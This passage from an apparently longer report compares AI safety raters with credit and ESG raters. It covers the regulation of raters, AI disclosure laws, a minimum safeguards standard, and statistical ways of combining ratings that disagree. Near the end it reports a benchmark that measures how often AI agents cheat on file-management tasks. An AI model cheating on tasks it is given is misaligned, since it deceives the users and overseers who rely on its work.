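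Choosing at random which suggestions to publish first would deal with that problem. Stelling and colleagues wrote a suggestion for each of their 780 combinations of company and indicator. For its next assessment, SaferAI could publish a random half of its suggestions, wait six months, compare how many of each half companies had adopted, and then publish the rest. Companies might guess some of the withheld suggestions from their scores, which would make the effect of publishing look smaller, and SaferAI would have to hold back useful advice for half a year.

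## Rules for raters and ways to use ratings that disagree

Governments have regulated credit raters since the 2000s, and the European Union began regulating ESG raters in July 2026. Both sets of rules cover what raters disclose and how they handle conflicts of interest, but neither prescribes a scoring method.

### Credit raters after 2008

The United States set up a registration system for credit raters in 2006 and strengthened it after the raters' mortgage ratings failed. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission inspects registered raters every year, and raters must publish their methods and the record of their past ratings. The commission's rules also prohibit a rater from rating a security if it advised the issuer on how to get the rating.

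The European Union passed its own law on credit raters in 2009, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has supervised them since 2011. They may not sell consulting to the companies they rate.

The United States and Europe still allow issuers to pay for their own ratings, and they still let each rater choose its methods. American law forbids the Securities and Exchange Commission to regulate the substance of ratings, and European law has a similar ban. One reason for such bans is that if regulators prescribed a method, every rater would repeat any mistake in it. Another is that governments borrow money, so they have an interest in how raters judge government debt.

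Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. Many of those rules had made banks and funds rely on the ratings, which guaranteed demand for them even when they were poor forecasts.

### ESG raters in Europe and Britain

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) takes much the same approach to ESG ratings. It has applied since 2 July 2026, according to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*. Existing raters had a month to tell ESMA that they meant to continue, and all but the smallest had until 2 November to apply for authorisation. Small raters can follow lighter rules for three years.

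Raters must publish their methods, data sources, ownership, business model and main conflicts of interest. They must also explain how they estimate missing data, and whether a score concerns a company's effect on the world, its financial risks or both. Subscribers and rated companies get further details, including the rater's policy on revising old data. Refinitiv could still rewrite its past scores under this rule, but it would have to explain its policy for doing so.

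The regulation calls for separate environmental, social and governance scores. A rater may combine them into one only if it discloses the weights. Beyond that, the European Union leaves methods to the raters, so two raters could obey every rule and still give the same company opposite scores. It forbids ESMA and national authorities to interfere with the methods, arguing that variety serves users' different needs and promotes competition.

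The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. An ESG rater may not also sell consulting, audits or credit ratings. An analyst can't help rate a company that employed them in the past year, and if an analyst leaves for a company they rated, the rater must review the analyst's last year of work. Before its first rating, a company gets two working days to point out factual errors, but it has no say in the score.

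However, the ban on selling other services applies only to the legal entity that issues the ratings, so corporate groups such as Moody's and S&P can own both a credit rater and an ESG rater. This may allow the bias researchers found after the two groups bought ESG raters, because the owner still gains from keeping a credit client happy. ESMA can act on conflicts that arise from ownership, and can order a rater to stop issuing ratings if nothing else works.

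Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its final rules for ESG raters on 3 November 2026, as Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026) reported. According to the FCA's *PS26/22*, raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028. The FCA's earlier proposals included minimum disclosures about methods, data sources, conflicts and objectives, according to Portfolio Adviser's *FCA unveils sweeping plan to regulate ESG ratings by 2028*. The law firm Foot Anstey says companies would be able to correct factual errors before and after publication.

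Applying the European rules for ESG ratings to AI safety ratings would not cover most of the current raters. The regulation exempts nonprofits and individuals, such as academics and journalists, who publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes. The Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman and probably the Stanford researchers would be exempt, as would SaferAI and FAR.AI if they didn't charge for ratings. Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis, which are businesses, would probably have to comply, and Gray Swan might have to move the testing it sells to developers into a separate company.

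The clearest case of an AI rater advising a company it rates is SaferAI, which helped G42 with its safety framework. The nonprofit exemption could leave such advice unregulated. The European Union asks exempt ESG raters to follow the transparency rules voluntarily where they can. A law for AI raters could go further and remove the exemption for any nonprofit that advises the companies it rates.

### Whether all raters should use one method

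With a single official method, companies would know what to improve, readers would have only one method to learn, and companies could not quote only the rater that scored them highest.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, nevertheless oppose standard ESG ratings. They argue that a standard would lock in an imperfect measure, which companies could learn to manipulate and nobody would have much reason to improve. They also doubt that one set of weights could represent everybody's values, and use an old voting paradox to explain why. Suppose three investors rank three companies:

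| Investor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three investors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each investor's ranking is consistent, but majority voting can't combine the three rankings into one.

This is a good argument against official weights but a weaker one against common measurement, because people with different values can still agree on how much carbon dioxide a factory released. Berg and colleagues want regulators to standardise what companies report about facts like these. About 80% of the data supplier Trucost's figures for companies' direct emissions and purchased energy are estimates, largely because reporting is voluntary. Raters who estimate differently will disagree about figures that the company could have reported.

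They also want raters to disclose their methods and publish sub-scores in a common set of categories. They compare switching raters now to changing phones and finding that the old charger no longer fits.

Common categories would be especially useful for AI, where the governance scores from the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI cover different subjects. If both raters also reported sub-scores for "whistleblowing" and "risk decisions", readers could compare those sub-scores, and neither rater would have to change its overall method.

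### What AI disclosure laws give every rater

So far, AI lawmakers have concentrated on the companies rather than on raters, but their rules could still help raters by giving them the same evidence. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar requirements for frameworks and incidents and was due to take effect in January 2027.

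In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. This helps raters less, because the framework may never become public. Mistral signed the code in 2025, but raters still had no published framework from it in July 2026. Incident reports also go to governments first, so raters may see only what officials or companies choose to release.

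When every company has to publish a framework, raters no longer have to decide how to score a missing one, but they can still disagree about what a framework means. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. It is also unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53.

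Raters will also keep choosing different subjects and weights. These laws focus on catastrophic risk, so they provide little evidence that all raters can use about military work, training data or energy use. More disclosure could even widen disagreement, as it has among ESG raters, although readers would see more easily what the raters disagreed about.

### A minimum standard instead of a ranking

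Raters can also avoid some disagreements by asking only whether a model is good enough. FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard. The standard lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand, and other developers already defend against all of them in their products. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

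A minimum standard can produce more agreement than a ranking. Suppose one rater scores models A, B and C at 90, 85 and 30, and another scores them at 80, 88 and 25. The raters disagree about whether A or B is best, but with a pass mark of 60 they both pass A and B and fail C. They would still disagree about models close to the pass mark.

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a failure means known techniques can defeat the model even though other developers have already found defences. FAR.AI suggests governments could require the AI they buy to meet the standard, or use the standard to decide which models to test more closely.

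A standard based on what competitors already do is hard to dismiss as impractical. But if the whole industry's defences were poor, the standard would be too low, and developers that passed would have little reason to do more. Developers might also block only the listed attacks. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard over time and kept some of the attacks in its leaderboard tests secret, which should help with both problems.

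Safety frameworks could have a minimum standard too, although it would work better for some subjects than others. For each category, Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best company on every indicator:

| Category | Median company | Matching the best on every indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
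| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance looks like the best place to start. The strongest commitments from different companies together already cover most of what SaferAI asks for, although no single company has made all of them. In risk analysis, even a standard built from the best existing commitments would be weak.

### How much averaging helps

Someone who wants a ranking could average several raters' scores. To see how much this might help, suppose that each score is the truth about a company plus an error:

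score = truth + error

Suppose also that each rater's scores have a variance of 1, and that the errors are equally large for every rater and unrelated to the truth or to one another. Two raters' scores then have only the truth in common, so the correlation between their scores, r, is the share of the variance that comes from the truth. The remaining 1 − r comes from error.

Averaging k ratings leaves the truth unchanged, but the independent errors partly cancel, so their variance falls to (1 − r) ÷ k. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from the truth:

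reliability = r ÷ [r + (1 − r) ÷ k] = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

This is known in psychology as the Spearman–Brown formula. The six ESG raters in *Aggregate Confusion*, by Berg and colleagues, had an average correlation of 0.54. The reliability of their average would be (6 × 0.54) ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.54) = 3.24 ÷ 3.70, or about 0.88. The table also shows a correlation of 0.36, the average in a later study of seven ESG raters:

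| Ratings averaged | Reliability if r = 0.36 | Reliability if r = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Each extra rating helps less than the one before. If the correlation between ratings is 0.54, going from one rating to three raises the reliability of their average by 0.24, while going from three to six raises it by only another 0.10.

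### Using some raters to correct another

Averaging the ratings gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns* (Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, 2022) presents an alternative for researchers studying how ESG performance relates to something else, such as share returns.

Errors in a rating make the relationship between ESG performance and returns look weaker than it is. Suppose each extra point of true ESG performance goes with an extra 0.5 points of return, but half the variance in rater A's scores is error unrelated to performance. A researcher who regresses returns on A's scores will find only 0.25 extra points of return per point of A's score.

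The researcher can correct this with scores from rater B, in two steps. The first is to predict A's scores from B's. If the two raters' errors are unrelated, B's scores contain no information about A's mistakes, so the mistakes drop out of the prediction. The second step is to compare returns with these predicted scores instead of A's original ones. With one other rater, this gives:

corrected effect = covariance(returns, B) ÷ covariance(A, B)

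If the truth has a variance of 1, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 1, so the result is 0.5, the true effect.

Berg and colleagues applied the method to seven raters' scores for 1,297 companies between 2015 and 2020. In the typical case, the estimated effect on returns roughly doubled. The estimated share of error in a rater's scores ranged from 24% to 98.5%. The researchers still advise against discarding the noisiest rater, Truvalue Labs, because its scores helped correct the others.

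The predicted scores can also serve as new ratings. When the researchers ranked companies by corrected versions of MSCI's scores, fewer than half of the companies in MSCI's original top fifth stayed in the top fifth.

They also tested the method on simulated data with three raters and a true effect of 0.5. It gave estimates between 0.52 and 0.54 however noisy the first rater was. A simple average of the three did better than the first rater alone when that rater was noisy, but worse when it was accurate.

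The full method needs at least three raters, one to correct and two to correct it with. If the two corrections differ, at least one of the raters is unsuitable. The researchers start with all the available raters and remove some until the rest give consistent answers. In the tests on share returns, they nearly always had to leave Moody's out of the correction, and they think overlapping errors are the most likely reason.

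### Why neither method works well for AI

Averaging reduces only the errors that raters don't share. Suppose two raters have a correlation of 0.54, but only 0.40 of it comes from the truth and the other 0.14 comes from a shared error. The formula still gives a reliability of 0.88 for the average of six such raters. The real figure is 0.40 ÷ (0.54 + 0.46 ÷ 6), or about 0.65. Adding more raters could never raise it above 0.40 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.74.

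Shared errors also weaken the correction. Suppose raters A and B in the example share an error with a variance of 0.5. The bottom of the fraction rises from 1 to 1.5, and the corrected effect becomes 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33, which is better than 0.25 but still too low. Comparing corrections from different raters won't reveal the problem if all the raters share the error.

AI raters are likely to share errors because they rely on the same company documents and sometimes on one another's work. The three company ratings from July 2025 had an average correlation of 0.82, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.93 for their average. That figure would be far too high if, for example, all three raters had trusted the same misleading model card.

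Both methods also assume that raters measure the same thing. Suppose one company scores 80 for its written commitments and 20 for its safety research, and another scores 20 and 80. Both average 50, so a reader can't tell from the averages which company has better commitments. The formula treats the difference between a company's two scores as error even if both are correct.

ESG ratings have this problem too, because raters cover different subjects. The 0.88 therefore measures how well an average reflects what the six raters have in common, which may not be what an investor cares about.

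With AI ratings, the correction might also drop what SaferAI was trying to add, because predicting SaferAI's scores from the transparency index would keep mainly the part related to openness. Even without this problem, researchers couldn't estimate the correction reliably, because there are so few companies and no agreed safety outcome to compare the scores with.

### Starting from category scores

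Readers can avoid mixing unlike subjects by ignoring the overall scores at first and looking at the categories:

1. Decide what matters for the decision before looking at any grades.
2. Find the category or test closest to it, and read the indicators, because two categories with the same name can cover different things.
3. Check the date, the model version and how the rater treated missing evidence.
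4. Average scores only if the raters measured the same thing and gathered most of their evidence separately. Otherwise, keep the scores side by side.
5. Treat small gaps as ties, and read the raters' reasoning where the gaps are large.

A job applicant choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI might care most about how thoroughly each company tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic is well ahead overall in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, but both companies have a C+ for risk assessment. OpenAI's score in that category is slightly higher because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. SaferAI's rating doesn't help compare their testing, since it covers only what companies promise to do. The applicant would learn more from the two companies' latest model cards, or from asking about testing at the interview.

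The same procedure clarifies the dispute over Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute and SaferAI disagree about which company has the better safety framework, but only by a small margin, so someone interested only in frameworks can treat the companies as equal.

**A buyer** usually needs a rating of a model, not of the company that made it. A business that wants an agent to manage its files could start by setting a maximum cheating rate. On Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon would meet a limit of 10%, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would not. A limit of 5% would also exclude Neon, so the buyer should choose the limit before seeing which models it excludes.

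The buyer should then test the remaining models on its own work, because a public benchmark may not resemble that work. If a model completes 100 varied tasks without cheating, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. That may be acceptable for sorting invoices but not for deleting customer records. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model, since the old results would no longer apply.

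A regulator can use disagreements between raters to decide what to investigate. For example, SaferAI marked DeepMind down for wording that leaves decisions to the company, while other raters were less concerned. A regulator with the power to request internal documents could find out who makes those decisions and what evidence they use, which no outside rater can see.

It should also inspect some practices that every rater praises, in case they all relied on the same inaccurate document. If it had time for ten inspections, it might choose seven because raters disagreed and three at random. The random checks would also give it a rough idea of how often companies' public documents are wrong.

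Regulators should be cautious about writing any rater's overall grade into law. American agencies did this with credit ratings and later had to undo it. Requiring a specific practice or test result would be safer than requiring a B from the Future of Life Institute, because the institute can change its indicators, experts and weights in any edition. If a government adopted FAR.AI's standard for its own purchases, it would need to approve each new version and let a second organisation run the tests.
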